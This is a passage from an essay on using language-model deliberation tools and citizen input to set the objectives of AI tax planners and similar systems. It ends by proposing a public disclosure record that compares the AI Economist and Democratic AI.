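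Language models could make deliberation faster. The best-known attempt is DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Koster, who worked on the vote-trained rule, and Parkes, who worked on the AI Economist, helped to develop. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A counting rule uses these predicted rankings to pick a statement, the members criticise it, and the system writes a revised version. Like the planner in Democratic AI, the system searches for what it predicts people will vote for.

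Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The lead was modest, but groups also disagreed less afterwards, and the findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the UK population.

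*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes two objections to the goal itself. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and Palomo Hernández argues that the target, training data and counting method all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues, who developed the system, share some of this concern and warned in 2026 that seeking the approval of very large groups could produce bland statements with little content.

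Generative social choice keeps more of the disagreement by selecting several statements that proportionally represent the range of opinion. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) tested a newer version with GPT-4o on opinions about city improvements and on drug reviews. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because even with an AI mediator people have to keep reading and writing. This saves time, but people have to trust a model to predict what they would say, and perhaps when a good argument would have changed their minds.

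These systems have all produced text, which somebody still has to translate into a formula before a tax planner can maximise it.

### What gets lost between a statement and a formula

Suppose a citizens' assembly agrees to "raise the incomes of the poorest without a large fall in total income". If a fall of more than 10% counts as large, the moderate tax from the earlier example is best. If the limit is 35%, the heavy tax is best, because it lowers total income by 33%. Members who would disagree about the limit can all support the sentence, and may do so only because it is vague. An engineer who then sets the limit at 10% makes a choice that the assembly did not make.

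A formula also leaves out reasons that nobody can measure. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a more careful way to turn goals into a formula. Designers ask why each stated goal matters until they reach the fundamental ones, choose measurable outcomes to represent those, and then fit weights to people's preferences. For example, an assembly that wants higher incomes so that everyone can afford a decent home might do better to measure income after rent. The method keeps every set of weights that fits people's answers. If the answers allow any *k* between 3 and 8, the moderate tax ranks best across that whole range, so the assembly does not need to settle on an exact value.

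Written reasons do not always add information. In the heart study, 13 respondents explained their choices, and the weighted formula correctly predicted 82.3% of their answers to new questions. Language models that were also given the explanations were correct at most 79.2% of the time. But the new questions involved the same six outcomes, so the test could not detect whether the explanations contained a reason to add a seventh.

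Citizens can also supply the numbers themselves. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a method for allocating cultural funding in the Swiss city of Winterthur, participants divide points among shared values. If "curiosity and interest" gets 19% of the points, the algorithm assigns it 19% of the budget reserved for shared values. Participants also decide how to balance that part of the budget against individual votes. Members of a tax assembly could similarly choose the limits and weights themselves by first discussing their goals and then comparing outcomes, as the respondents in the heart study did.

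### Kasy's case for wider control

Kasy argues that the public needs democratic control over data and computing resources as well as objectives. Companies exist mainly to make a profit, so voluntary ethics will rarely lead them to choose an objective that costs them money. Change therefore depends on outside pressure, such as strikes, boycotts, press coverage, lawsuits and legislation. Kasy also values self-determination for its own sake and wants the people affected to have a say at many levels of society, not just in national elections.

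Control of the objective may not be enough. Advertisers in Taobao's ad auctions could demand different weights, but they could not predict how those weights would affect their profits without the auction records and the computers to rerun the auctions.

One objection is that the process demands too much of participants. Eight of the 23 people in the food project dropped out, even though the researchers paid them. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can reasonably design an algorithm alone when there is already a legitimate measure of success. Participation is more worthwhile when people disagree about the goal, as they do about taxes.

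A second objection is that the public lacks expertise. Freedman and colleagues point out that people who judge a patient with skin cancer in remission should be able to ask about the prognosis. The heart study avoids part of this problem by asking people only which results they prefer and leaving the method of allocation to the optimiser, but the researchers and clinical experts still chose the six results.

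Capture by organised interests is harder to prevent. Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, coordination or knowledge can dominate consultations. An industry association could send staff to every meeting about a tax planner, while a parent with two jobs might not attend any. Paying participants and choosing them by lot would help. But Kasy's argument about self-interest also applies to governments, because officials who control the data and computers may use them to stay in power. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check the designers' work, whoever is in control.

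### The disclosure record

A short public record would let them do this. It should name the designer and funder, state the objective and the welfare weights it implies, and describe the policy space, simulated agents, baselines, electorate and evaluation population. It should also show how the result changes when the designers vary each of these. The table gives a brief version of this record for the 2022 papers on the two best-known systems.

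| | AI Economist | Democratic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designer and employer | Researchers mainly at Salesforce | Researchers mainly at DeepMind |
| Objective | Equality × productivity, or utility weighted by inverse income | Predicted votes, from a hand-written formula |
| Implied weights | For equality × productivity with four agents: 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0, from poorest to richest | An undecided player with 2 coins counts five times as much as one with 10 |
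| Policy space | A rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, with equal refunds | Any division of the whole fund, with no memory of earlier rounds |
| Simulated agents | Self-interested learners who want coins and dislike work | Programs that imitate recorded players |
| Baselines | No tax, US schedule, Saez formula | Three traditional payout rules, a rule trained on rational players, human referees |
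| Electorate | None | Online workers in the UK and USA, with one rich player in each unequal group |
| Evaluation population | Simulated agents (people played only under a 2020 schedule) | New workers from the same platforms |
| Effect of changing the objective | Similar tax rates with four agents, different ones with ten | Similar rule when the formula's slope changed; no test without dividing by endowment |
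| Effect of changing the agents | Tax rates depended on which materials the skilled agents could reach | Training on rational players produced a less popular rule |
| Effect of changing the electorate | Does not apply | Support against the liberal egalitarian rule ranged from 43.5% to 64.5% with the poorer players' endowments; no test with a rich majority |

A critic can use the record to decide what to test next. Zheng and colleagues describe their schedules as approximately optimal for the tax brackets they fixed, so someone who favours a wealth tax could ask for a planner that can set one.

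Designers should publish the objective and the measures of success before training starts. Otherwise they can choose whichever measure makes the result look best, and readers cannot tell.

Some existing rules cover parts of this record. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, including what the system optimises for, its main assumptions, its data and its test results. However, the documentation is for regulators rather than the public, and the Act's list of high-risk uses covers decisions about who gets welfare benefits but does not mention the design of tax schedules. UK government policy requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, including each tool's owner, purpose and data. Neither set of rules explicitly requires designers to calculate the welfare weights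 their objective implies or to retrain the system with a rival objective.
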